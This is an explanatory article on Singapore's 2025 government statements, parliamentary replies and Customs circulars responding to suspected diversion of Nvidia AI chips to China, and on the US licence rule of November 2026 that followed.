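# Singapore Customs' 2025 public statements and advisories on Nvidia chip diversion

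## Why Singapore came under suspicion and how it first answered

In 2025 the Singapore government issued press statements, parliamentary replies and notices to traders about Nvidia's artificial intelligence (AI) chips. US officials suspected that chips were being diverted to China through Singapore despite American export controls. Diversion means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared to the seller or the authorities. Singapore Customs, which handles import and export permits, wrote one of the documents alone and another with the Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI). The rest came from ministers and the police.

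### The chips, the controls and the port

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out many calculations in parallel. Developers use large numbers of them to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the Californian company that designs them, made $115 billion of its $130 billion revenue from data centres in the year to 26 January 2025, according to its annual report. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro build some of the GPUs into servers, the rack-mounted computers that fill a data centre, and sell the complete machines. As Tom's Hardware points out, individual chips are much harder to trace once they are shipped inside a server.

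The United States has restricted the sale of high-performance AI chips to China since 2022, according to Singapore Law Watch. Washington worries that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces and speed up its AI industry. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that the restrictions didn't cover, including the H800 and later the H20. Nvidia (2025) told investors that on 9 April 2025 the US government informed it that the H20 would now need a licence for export to China.

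These are unilateral export controls, which one country imposes by itself, but they continue to apply to the goods after they leave that country. A Singapore company that lawfully buys a US-origin server may still need American permission to ship it to a third country, which US rules call a re-export. The rules can also cover transfers within a single foreign country. CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026) reported, for example, that a US measure of November 2026 requires a licence to "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" advanced chips to Singapore.

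A system of this kind is hard to apply in Singapore. The country's trade is three times its gross domestic product, and much of that is transshipment, the movement of goods through a port or hub on their way to another country. Each stop is a chance to change the declared destination, and a seller in California may know only the first buyer. Singapore Customs learns about the cargo mainly from traders' permit applications, which can lack detail. In *Full Declaration of Product Information in Permit Applications* (2025), the agency asked for fuller product descriptions, saying this would give it "better visibility of the cargo flows through Singapore".

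Multinational companies often run their purchasing from a regional office in Singapore, so a supplier's accounts can show large sales to Singapore for goods that never pass through it. Much of the argument in early 2025 came from mistaking these billed sales for shipments.

### DeepSeek and the letter from Congress

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model that rivalled American ones. Within days its free assistant was the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and US technology shares had lost about $1 trillion in value, according to The Star's *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips, source says* (2025). DeepSeek said that it had trained the model on Nvidia's H800 chips, but many in Washington doubted that it had used only those. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, said that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia chips and found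 ways around the export controls, as quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*.

Bloomberg reported on 31 January that White House and FBI officials were trying to find out whether DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore, according to Mothership's *US govt looking into whether DeepSeek beat export ban* (2025). Fox Business' *US reportedly investigating whether China's DeepSeek used restricted AI chips* cited a Reuters source who said that the Commerce Department was looking into a similar question, and that chip smuggling to China had been tracked out of countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and described open inquiries rather than findings.

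On 29 January, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the National Security Advisor, Michael Waltz, asking the administration to consider restricting Nvidia's H20 chip (House Select Committee on China, 2025). They said DeepSeek had made extensive use of the H20 and the H800, which Nvidia had designed so that it could sell them without breaching the export controls then in force. They did not accuse anyone in Singapore of supplying DeepSeek, but later in the letter they named Singapore as an example of a third country with a high risk of diversion. They wrote that such countries should face strict licensing "absent a willingness to crack down on PRC transshipment through their territory".

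The lawmakers' only evidence was that Singapore had accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, although they wrote in the letter that Nvidia had revealed that most of these shipments ultimately went to users outside Singapore. Their footnote cites Nvidia's quarterly report, in which the company wrote that "most shipments associated with Singapore revenue were to locations other than Singapore" and that shipments to Singapore were insignificant. The lawmakers had mistaken a note about where sales were invoiced for a sign that the chips passed through Singapore, but chips that never arrived there could not have been transshipped through it. The 22% could still bear on diversion if a company in Singapore ordered chips and had them sent straight to another country under a false account of who would use them, but the lawmakers did not make that argument in the letter.

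### The statement of 1 February

The Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI) replied to the reports with a short *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025). Nearly everything in it that bears on the allegation comes from Nvidia. The ministry repeated the 22% figure and quoted the sentence in Nvidia's filing about shipments. It also relayed Nvidia's explanation that many customers use their Singapore entities to buy chips for products destined for the US and other Western countries, and Nvidia's view that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained any export-controlled products from Singapore.

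That last point is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia had an interest in the answer: tighter licensing would reduce its sales. A chip designer is also better placed to know its own customers than their buyers. The ministry did not report any check of its own.

Speaking for itself, MTI said that Singapore is a business hub where major American and European companies have large operations, that its customs and police would continue to work closely with their US counterparts, and that it acts firmly against those who break the rules. It also said that it expected "US companies, like Nvidia, to comply with US export controls and our domestic legislation". That sentence placed the duty on the American seller and did not mention local resellers or data-centre firms, the sort of intermediaries the reports were about. On 18 February, ministers extended the expectation to every company operating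 in Singapore.

### Billed to Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Tan See Leng, the Second Minister for Trade and Industry, told Parliament that "physical delivery of products sold by Nvidia to Singapore" made up less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue. He based this figure on "our checks", according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), and added that the products were mainly used in Singapore, by major enterprises and the government. He understood that the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore had involved no shipment into the country.

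Both percentages cover the same three months, August to October 2024, according to *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says* (Gao and Heijmans, 2025). The table below uses Nvidia's filings to convert them into dollars. The amounts billed are Nvidia's figures, and the shares in the first two rows and the dollar ceilings are calculated from them.

| Period | Nvidia's total revenue | Billed to Singapore | Physically delivered to Singapore |
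|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to 27 October 2024 | $35.08 billion | $7.70 billion (21.9%) | Under 1%, so under $351 million (Tan) |
| Nine months to 27 October 2024 | $91.17 billion | $17.36 billion (19.0%) | "Insignificant" (Nvidia) |
| Year to 26 January 2025 | $130.50 billion | $23.68 billion (18%) | Under 2%, so under $2.61 billion (Nvidia) |

Less than 5% of the amount billed to Singapore in the quarter in dispute can therefore have been for goods that arrived there. The full-year row comes from the annual report that Nvidia signed eight days after the debate. The report's upper limit is higher than Tan's, but the two don't conflict, because his covers a quarter and the report's covers a year.

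Jamus Lim, an opposition member, had used different numbers. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), he said that Nvidia booked $91 billion in the nine months to October 2024. He said "around $7 billion" of this came from Singapore, which was more than the $12 billion from China and around 20% of the total. These figures are inconsistent, since $7 billion is less than $12 billion and is about 8% of $91 billion.

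The $91 billion, $12 billion and 20% figures match the nine-month column of Nvidia's report, but the $7 billion figure does not. It may have come from the single-quarter column, which lists $7.7 billion for Singapore. Or Lim may have said, or meant to say, "around $17 billion", which would fit the other figures. No source settles which. Either way, the error does not affect Lim's point that a large share of a sensitive product appeared under Singapore's name and that this invited action from Washington. Lim did not allege fraud, and called the practice legitimate accounting.

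Tan explained that the 22% figure, which covered a single quarter, reflected where Nvidia billed its customers. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, said it was not unusual for goods to be billed in one place and delivered to another, because many companies run regional or global headquarters from Singapore.

### What the 1% figure can show

If less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from goods delivered to Singapore, the 22% does not measure the chips passing through its port, which is enough to answer the letter from Congress. The figure is weaker evidence that no restricted chips passed through Singapore, because 1% of Nvidia's revenue is still a lot of hardware, and the statement that the goods were "mainly" in use locally leaves some of them unaccounted for.

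Two weeks after the debate, the home affairs and law minister, K Shanmugam, described a police case in which Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to Singapore-based companies, and the servers had then gone to Malaysia. The government assessed that the servers might contain Nvidia chips, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). The servers physically entered Singapore, but it is unclear whether Tan's 1% included them, since the suppliers were Dell and Supermicro rather than Nvidia.

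No source specifies whether the 1% includes other companies' servers that contain Nvidia chips, so what follows is inference. Tan spoke of products "sold by Nvidia" and measured them against Nvidia's revenue. When Dell sells a server, the revenue is Dell's. Nvidia's revenue comes from selling the GPUs to the server maker, and Nvidia records that sale where the server maker is billed. The 1% therefore probably excludes such servers. Tan's officials may instead have used import permits to count anything with an Nvidia chip in it, but he did not describe the method, and such a count would not easily convert into a share of Nvidia's revenue.

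The amounts are large enough for the omission to matter. Prosecutors valued the alleged offences in the server case at more than $390 million, according to Chambers and Partners' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers*. Nvidia's own deliveries to Singapore in the quarter were worth at most $351 million. The comparison is rough, because the $390 million covers whole servers and may not all fall within that quarter. Still, this one alleged scheme was about as large as the entire flow the ministers had described to Parliament, and it probably ran through a channel their figure did not cover.

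Nvidia's later assurances have a similar limit. In April 2025 it said that products linked to its Singapore revenue ship to places such as the United States and Taiwan, "not to China", in a statement carried by Claims Journal (2025). In August its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that Singapore had again accounted for 22% of quarterly revenue, and that over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there was for US-based customers, according to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). This is good evidence that the invoices are mostly what Singapore said they were. But Dell and Supermicro are also US-based customers, and Kress did not specify whether her figure counts direct buyers. If it does, the 99% would include a GPU that went to Dell and came back to Singapore inside a server.

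### The statements of 2025 in order

The government's later statements shifted from Nvidia's accounts to the conduct of companies in Singapore. The police announced charges against three men, Fortune's Lionel Lim (2025) reported, and in April Singapore Customs issued traders a joint advisory, *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025). In October a second company, Megaspeed, came under scrutiny. US officials were examining whether the Singapore data-centre firm, a large buyer of Nvidia hardware, had helped Chinese companies get round the controls, and Singapore's police were investigating it under local law, according to *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025). That investigation was still open in November 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*.

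| Date in 2025 | Who spoke | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Ministry of Trade and Industry | Relays Nvidia's account of the 22% and of DeepSeek; expects US companies to obey US controls |
| 18 February | Tan See Leng and Vivian Balakrishnan, in Parliament | Under 1% of Nvidia's revenue physically delivered to Singapore |
| 27 February | Singapore police | Three men charged with fraud over servers |
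| 3 March | K Shanmugam, at a press conference | Servers from Dell and Supermicro entered Singapore and went on to Malaysia |
| 4 April | MTI and Singapore Customs | Circular 01/2025, the joint advisory on export controls for advanced chips and AI |
| About 9 October | Singapore police | Megaspeed under investigation for possible breaches of local law |
| 14 October | Singapore Customs | Circular 09/2025, on full product information in permit applications |

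## What Singapore said it owed to US export controls

Ministers told Parliament on 18 February 2025 that Singapore enforces multilateral export controls, which many states agree on, but has no legal duty to enforce unilateral ones. They did not claim that Singapore enforced the American chip controls. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in effect since January 2003, gives the multilateral controls the force of law in Singapore.

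### How the Strategic Goods (Control) Act works

The Act requires traders to get a permit from Singapore Customs before they move certain military and dual-use goods. Dual-use goods are civilian goods that also have a military use or a use in making weapons of mass destruction. A minister specifies the controlled goods in a published order under section 4A, according to Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (2002). The current order, the Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2025, replaced the 2024 order on 1 December 2025, according to Singapore Customs' *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control Legislations* (2025).

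Singapore's control list follows international ones. Feroz (2025), in *Updates to Singapore’s Strategic Trade Controls*, told an industry seminar that the military part comes from the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and related technology. The dual-use part comes from the European Union's list, which combines the items of four regimes: Wassenaar, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Tan See Leng named the same four regimes in Parliament.

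Whether a trader needs a permit also depends on what happens to the goods in Singapore. The table lists the definitions from Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* alongside the permit rules that Feroz set out.

| Activity | What it means | What the trader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Taking goods out of Singapore, except goods in transit or transshipment | A permit for anything on the list |
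| Transshipment | Unloading goods and loading them again for another country, with no recipient in Singapore | A permit for goods on a shorter list, and for other listed goods that stay in a free trade zone beyond 21 days (air) or 45 days (sea) |
| Transit | Goods pass through on the same ship or aircraft without unloading | A permit on the same pattern, with a separate short list |
| Electronic transfer | Sending controlled technology abroad, or making it available there from a computer in Singapore | A permit for listed technology |
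| Brokering | Arranging a deal that moves controlled goods from one foreign country to another | Registration, for five categories of military goods |

Whether a shipment counts as an export or a transshipment depends largely on its paperwork. If a Singapore company buys a listed machine, takes delivery and sends it on to Malaysia, the shipment is an export and always needs a permit. If the same machine passes through the port on a through bill of lading, a transport document that names a foreign destination from the start, only the narrower transshipment rules apply.

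The brokering rule is relevant to sales that Nvidia bills to Singapore but delivers elsewhere. Because the registration requirement covers only military categories, the Act does little to restrict a Singapore office that has chips shipped directly from Taiwan to a third country.

Under Singapore's catch-all rule, goods that are not on the control lists still need a permit if the trader knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for the missiles that carry them, or if Customs has notified the trader of such a use. This rule is much narrower than US concerns about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, also mentions advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage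 and disinformation. A server bound for a Chinese company's commercial chatbot would concern US officials but fall outside Singapore's catch-all.

It is an offence to move listed goods without a permit, make a false declaration in a permit application, give the wrong product code or breach a permit's conditions. Breaching the conditions can by itself bring a fine of up to S$50,000, a year in prison or both. Singapore Customs can also settle an offence out of court for up to S$10,000. It describes one case in which a court fined a freight forwarder for declaring controlled military connectors as ordinary ones. Customs also warns traders not to assume that another country's licence exemption applies in Singapore. Goods that require an American licence do not require a Singaporean one for that reason alone.

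### Nvidia's chips and the Singapore list

Tan treated the chips as outside the multilateral controls. After describing the Act, he cited the US rules on advanced semiconductors as an example of a unilateral control, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry.

The US classifies advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them under the codes 3A090 and 4A090. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists these as the main items under the latest American rule. Feroz showed traders every entry that changed in Singapore's 2025 order. The changed entries include neither code, nor anything from Category 4, which covers computers. This also suggests that ministers did not use the new order to adopt the American chip control.

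High-end Nvidia chips as a class therefore appear to be restricted only by the US, but that does not mean every server is free of Singapore's controls. According to Singapore Customs' *Scope of Control* (2026), control depends on "specifications and capability", so a trader has to compare each product with the technical limits in the order. The US rule also covers some hardware under the code 5A002, an entry for encryption products that is also in Singapore's order. A server could therefore need a Singapore permit because of its encryption functions, whatever GPUs it holds. Tan did not classify any particular Nvidia product. Prosecutors later charged the first three men in the server case with fraud, which is consistent with the servers needing no strategic goods permit but does not prove it.

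### The position of 18 February

Tan's prepared reply contains six separate propositions:

1. Singapore enforces multilateral export controls through the Act.
2. It currently has no legal obligation to enforce the unilateral controls of other countries.
3. It expects companies operating in Singapore to take such controls into account where they apply to the companies' international business, and to conduct that business transparently.
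4. It does not condone businesses that deliberately use their association with Singapore to get round foreign controls.
5. Singapore Customs helps foreign investigators, including American ones, where appropriate and as far as Singapore law permits.
6. The same regime applies to all trading partners.

Under Singapore law, the Act is the only export control law that binds traders. If a Singapore company owns US-origin servers that are not on the list and truthfully declares that it is sending them to China, Customs has no ground in the Act to stop the shipment unless it suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. This holds even if the shipment breaks US law, for which the company would have to answer to US authorities. Singapore does act when a company lies. Tan promised to investigate "deceptive or dishonest practices" used to evade controls, and the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan,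 added false declarations and "mis-accounting".

The US expects sellers of advanced chips to check who their buyers are, so someone who plans to divert servers usually has to deceive the supplier. That deception can be a crime in Singapore whether or not the goods are on a control list. But there may be no deception if a buyer honestly means to use the servers in Singapore and gets a better offer from abroad a year later. The servers may also stay where they are while a Chinese company rents them over the internet, so there is no shipment to declare.

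Tan used a stronger verb when Joan Pereira, the member for Tanjong Pagar, asked whether the government would issue guidelines for companies. He answered that firms in Singapore "are expected to abide by the country's export controls", according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's transcript. In ordinary English, abiding by a rule requires considerably more than taking it into account, because a company can take a rule into account and then decide to ignore it.

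The change in wording probably makes no legal difference, because both phrases describe what the government expects and a minister's spoken answer does not create an offence. Just before, in reply to another member, Yip Hon Weng, Tan had used the milder wording and repeated that Singapore had no obligation to enforce. Officials then kept to "take into account", which appears in the slides that Feroz showed traders in November 2025 and in a ministry statement a year later. A company that relied on the milder phrase would be reading Singapore's position more accurately, but it would still face American penalties.

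Tan did not promise Pereira any guidelines. He said it would be impossible to cover every control that a country might impose, but that the government would work with the US to educate businesses. The joint advisory on advanced chips came out less than seven weeks later.

### Two hundred countries

Balakrishnan explained the position by telling Parliament that any of the world's 200 countries could issue its own export measures, and that Singapore is not legally obliged to enforce them all. Because Singapore is small, it relies on rules that many countries accept, and he wanted to be able to say the same thing in Beijing and in Washington. He also had a practical reason for watching the American rules closely, since Singapore needs the most advanced AI chips but does not manufacture them, and so has to follow the export rules of those who do.

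This is a convincing argument against a general duty to enforce other countries' controls, because two countries' controls can contradict each other and no customs service could then apply both. It is a weaker argument against choosing to adopt one particular control. Section 4A allows the minister to list "any military or dual-use goods", even if no multilateral regime has listed them first. An AI chip with military uses seems to fit that description, so the government could probably require permits for advanced chips by issuing a new order, without enforcing the measures of the other 199 countries. But it would give up the even-handedness that Balakrishnan was defending. Singapore's own officials would have to decide which Chinese buyers to refuse, and it would be obvious that they were applying US policy.

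Jamus Lim, the opposition member who had raised Nvidia's sales figures, questioned the government about this element of choice. In a written question, he asked for the foreign-policy reasons behind Singapore's stance on re-exports of the chips since 2023, and how the government would repair the damage to its credibility. In the chamber, he asked whether facilitating transshipment was good or bad for the national interest, and whether the foreign ministry had a formal way to review trade decisions with consequences abroad. Balakrishnan replied that a very large volume of trade was normal for a hub like Singapore, and that the country would not let companies exploit its good name. He did not say whether there was a formal review process.

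In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. Singapore was in the second tier, and Lim also asked what the government would do to prevent a further downgrade. Balakrishnan said Singapore was "in good company with about 150 other countries". The US never enforced the rule, but by November 2026 Singapore was on a much shorter list.

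The letter from Congress implies that a hub that does not enforce US rules leaves a gap in them. This is a real difficulty because American officers do not run Singapore's port. If the local customs service does not apply a US control, much depends on what buyers tell their suppliers. Singapore answered that it helps when a partner raises a concern, and Tan said the foreign ministry and Customs already had arrangements with the US for investigating particular companies. But such help begins only once someone suspects a company, and by then the servers may be gone. A permit requirement would give Customs a reason to check the servers before they left.

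### The American licence rule of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the government restated its position, in slightly different words, at the start of the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Tan had said there was "currently" no legal obligation, whereas the ministry wrote that Singapore "does not enforce" unilateral controls. The ministry also disapproved of companies circumventing foreign controls "through fraud or dishonest practices", a qualification missing from Tan's reply. The addition brings the warning closer to what a Singapore court can punish, but it may only reflect a drafter's preference, because a government spokesperson left it out a few days later in a statement quoted in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026).

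That later statement responded to a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed on 16 November, which requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the companies involved meet certain reporting requirements.

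Firms with Chinese headquarters or parents have needed such licences since November 2023, wherever they are located, including in Singapore, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The new requirement therefore affects all other companies without an American parent, such as a Singaporean cloud company or the local branch of a Japanese bank. It covers even a sale between two data centres in Singapore. Tan told Parliament in 2025 that most of the industry's demand for advanced chips came from American cloud companies, so the exemption may still cover most of the local market.

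The second part of the rule applies worldwide. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already sell such access have 90 days to obtain a licence. This covers Chinese customers who rent servers without any goods crossing a border, which Singapore could not have prevented merely by adding chips to its export list.

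In its summary of the rule, BIS explained the licence requirement by saying that the five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It gave no separate reason for any of them and did not cite Singapore's legal position. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention Singapore. Officials may have weighed Singapore's refusal to enforce US controls, the Megaspeed affair, or only the volume of chips in the region.

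The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements, a lower status in the US export control system or the blacklisting of companies. How this applies to Singapore depends on what counts as tolerating evasion. Singapore's ministers would say that a country which prosecutes fraud and assists investigators does not tolerate it. An American official might disagree if a truthfully declared shipment broke US law, even though Singapore Customs had no power to stop it.

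### Singapore's response

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information and the Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry (formerly the Ministry of Trade and Industry) responded in a joint statement on 17 November. They were studying the measure, speaking to affected companies and discussing its scope with US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). They also noted the exemption for American companies.

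Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further the same day, saying his government could facilitate American checks if the US had concerns about how companies in Singapore were using advanced chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. He expected Singapore to lose some transshipment business but thought it could manage the loss. He was more concerned about the chips that companies and data centres use locally.

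The offer extended an existing practice. Balakrishnan had said in February 2025 that Singapore would facilitate investigations when a trading partner raised concerns, and that June BIS officers inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs described the inspection as voluntary, which suggests the company could have refused. Wong did not propose to make such checks compulsory. A firm with something to hide might still agree to one, since it now needs American licences to buy more chips, but the pressure would come from US law.

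Also on 17 November, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls. The two governments agreed to work out practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told reporters that he wanted Singapore to set the standard for trusted AI data centres. He said its cooperation with the new rules had impressed the State Department (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). He referred questions about continuing investigations to the Commerce and Justice departments. Exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore.

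## What the two Customs circulars asked traders to do

On 4 April 2025, the Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI) and Singapore Customs issued a joint advisory on advanced chips and AI, Circular 01/2025. Forty-five days earlier, Joan Pereira had asked in Parliament about industry guidelines, though no source shows that her question prompted the advisory. On 14 October, Customs issued Circular 09/2025 on the information traders give in permit applications. Both circulars went to traders and to declaring agents, the firms that apply for customs permits on a trader's behalf.

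Neither circular created an offence. The *Regulation of Imports and Exports Act 1995* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1995) lets a minister make regulations that carry fines and prison terms, and requires the minister to present them to Parliament. Circulars lack that legal force. Officials use them to explain existing law and to ask for things the law doesn't require, so a statement in a circular binds a trader only if a law already imposes the same duty.

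### The April advisory, paragraph by paragraph

The two agencies noted in the opening paragraph that several countries had imposed unilateral controls on advanced semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and AI technologies. They did not mention the United States or Nvidia. *Singapore Exporters* (2025), which the accountancy firm KPMG wrote for its clients, linked the reminder to "recent developments concerning the export of Nvidia chips".

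Paragraph 2 identifies the Strategic Goods (Control) Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Regulations as the Singapore laws that govern exports. The Regulations set the general rules on permits for goods entering or leaving the country. Paragraphs 3 to 6 contain the instructions to companies.

| Paragraph | Wording | What the agencies wanted | Singapore law behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "must" | Operate transparently and comply with applicable laws | The strategic goods, customs and import-export laws |
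| 4 | "should" | Follow other countries' export controls and take them into account | None |
| 5 | "should be aware" | Understand that fraud or dishonesty to evade export controls will bring action | Existing offences of fraud and false declaration |
| 6 | "encouraged" | Run a compliance programme, check customers and orders, get legal advice where necessary | None for most traders |

The agencies did not define "applicable laws" in paragraph 3. For a company that resells American servers, the phrase could include US law, but the agencies promised "firm and decisive action" only against those who violate Singapore's laws.

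In paragraph 5, the agencies said they would act against people who use fraud or dishonesty to evade "export controls that they are subject to", which need not be Singapore's own. The paragraph therefore covers a reseller that lies to evade US re-export rules, but not one that breaks them openly.

The agencies closed by saying that Singapore would support "continued access to leading edge technology for legitimate companies". If American suppliers and officials came to distrust Singapore companies in general, they could restrict sales to honest buyers too.

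### How lawyers read the advisory

Several law firms described the advisory in stronger terms than the agencies used. Taxise Asia, in Chambers and Partners' *Singapore Customs Circular Highlights Compliance Expectations for Advanced Semiconductors and AI Technologies*, told businesses that they "must also remain alert" to foreign controls, where the agencies had written "should". It also advised them to fit the compliance programme to their own export risks, a sensible step that the circular does not mention. Reed Smith wrote that compliance "is expected to extend beyond Singapore's own export controls".

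Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Issues Advisory on Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and AI Technologies* gives the strictest account of traders' obligations. The firm wrote that if goods come to Singapore from a "Country A", that country's export rules "will have to be complied with". It added that directors could be seen as breaching their duties of skill and care if their company had no compliance process, which the agencies had not mentioned.

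This is sound advice for a client, because American authorities can penalise a Singapore company whatever Singapore does. But nothing in the circular indicates that Singapore Customs would punish a breach of American rules as such, though a reader could take the advice to mean that. Rajah & Tann itself noted that Singapore has no duty to enforce such rules. Law firms also have some reason to prefer a strict reading, because they sell compliance advice.

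In the trade press, Export Compliance Daily's *Singapore Warns Companies About Using It to Circumvent Other Nations' Chip Export* (2025) also exaggerated by reporting that Singapore was "boosting enforcement", although the agencies had announced no new powers, staff or penalties.

Reed Smith also described an older case involving the strategic goods list. A Singapore company had told the Norwegian authorities that a sonar system was going to Indonesia, when the real end user was an entity in Myanmar that Norway had already rejected twice. In 2023 the company was fined more than S$1.1 million, but the offence was exporting strategic goods without Singapore permits, which applied because parts of the sonar were on Singapore's list. Prosecutors would need a different charge for an AI server that is not on the list.

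### How a firm carries out the checks

The agencies referred traders to a Customs handbook and a page on red flags, the warning signs of a suspicious order, for details of the recommended measures. Customs has since revised the handbook. The October 2025 edition, Singapore Customs' *A Handbook on the Strategic Trade Scheme (STS)* (2025), divides an internal compliance programme into seven elements: a written commitment from senior management, a named control officer, product classification, end-user screening, record-keeping, staff training and internal audits.

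Customs requires all seven only from companies that want a bulk permit, which lets a trader ship approved strategic goods for up to three years without asking for approval each time. The control officer needs the authority to stop a shipment, and ideally should not also be responsible for sales. The company should carry out internal audits at least every 18 months and report any known or suspected breach to Customs within seven days.

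Classifying a product requires technical knowledge, because its tariff code does not determine whether it is on Singapore's control list. Customs tells companies to classify their goods by Singapore's list rather than other countries' lists. An AI server trader that did only this might find its servers unlisted and stop there, even though it needed American permission to re-export them. It also has to classify them under the US rules, which is a good reason to take the legal advice that the agencies encouraged.

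Know-your-customer checks establish who the buyer is, and end-user screening establishes who will finally use the goods. In the handbook, they form a single procedure:

1. The control officer gives each customer a risk level and circulates the results to the sales and shipping staff.
2. When an order arrives, sales staff check the customer and the end user against those results and record what they find. The company also keeps a list of prohibited parties, for which it can draw on foreign governments' lists.
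3. Wherever possible, the company checks addresses, contact numbers and business registration, in case the buyer is a front for someone else.
4. An employee goes through a checklist of red flags for the order, and a colleague countersigns it.
5. If there is a red flag, the company makes further enquiries before it confirms or delivers anything.
6. If the answers leave doubts, it stops the transaction and asks Customs for advice.

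Customs warns that checking names against lists is not enough, because the lists contain only parties that have already been caught. It wants a second check because sales staff have an interest in completing the sale.

According to Singapore Customs' *Sanctioned Lists and Red Flags*, a trader should always know who the customer is, what the goods are for, where they are going and why the customer needs them. The page lists 16 red flags, one of which, an abnormal shipping route, also appears in the April advisory. Others that apply well to AI servers include a buyer who knows little about the specifications but insists on buying, one who declines installation and maintenance, and one who names a freight forwarder as the final user. Other parts of the guidance fit AI chips poorly because, as with the catch-all rule, Customs was mainly concerned with weapons of mass destruction.

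The handbook also covers end-user statements, the signed declarations that support a strategic goods permit. The foreign consignee, the company that receives the goods, signs the statement. If the consignee is not the end user, it must name the end user only if that party is known when the goods leave Singapore, so a foreign reseller that hasn't yet found a buyer doesn't have to name one.

Customs also tells bulk permit holders not to divert strategic goods to countries or end users "not approved by the supplying country". This rule makes a foreign government's decision part of Singapore's own permit system, and Singapore can suspend or revoke the permit of a company that breaks the terms. But the rule does not apply to an AI server that is not on Singapore's strategic goods list.

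### A change to the destination field

Four days after the advisory, Customs changed the rule for declaring the country of final destination on export permits. This change may have mattered more than the advisory to anyone shipping servers through Singapore. The March 2025 version of Singapore Customs' *Accurate Declaration of Permit Fields for the Import and Export of Goods* (2021) instructed traders to use the consignee's address on the commercial invoice. A company that sold servers to a Malaysian middleman could therefore follow the instructions and declare Malaysia, even if it knew the servers were going on to China.

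Customs updated that circular on 8 April 2025. Rajah & Tann and Reed Smith reported that traders now have to declare the country where the goods will finally end up. This did not create an offence either, but incorrect declarations were already an offence, and the company with the Malaysian middleman would now be making one if it declared "Malaysia".

### The October circular

Circular 09/2025 covers all goods. Customs wrote that it "expects" accurate and full information in six fields where they apply: goods description, brand, model, supplier or manufacturer, end use and general remarks. The older circular had already told traders not to give generic descriptions, but gave no guidance on brand, supplier or end use.

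Singapore Customs wrote that its purpose was to get a better view of cargo flows, which would strengthen supply chain security and the country's reputation as a trading hub. It referred to the April advisory and repeated its warning about dishonest practices to evade export controls, adding "such as misdeclarations". It did not name a company or an investigation.

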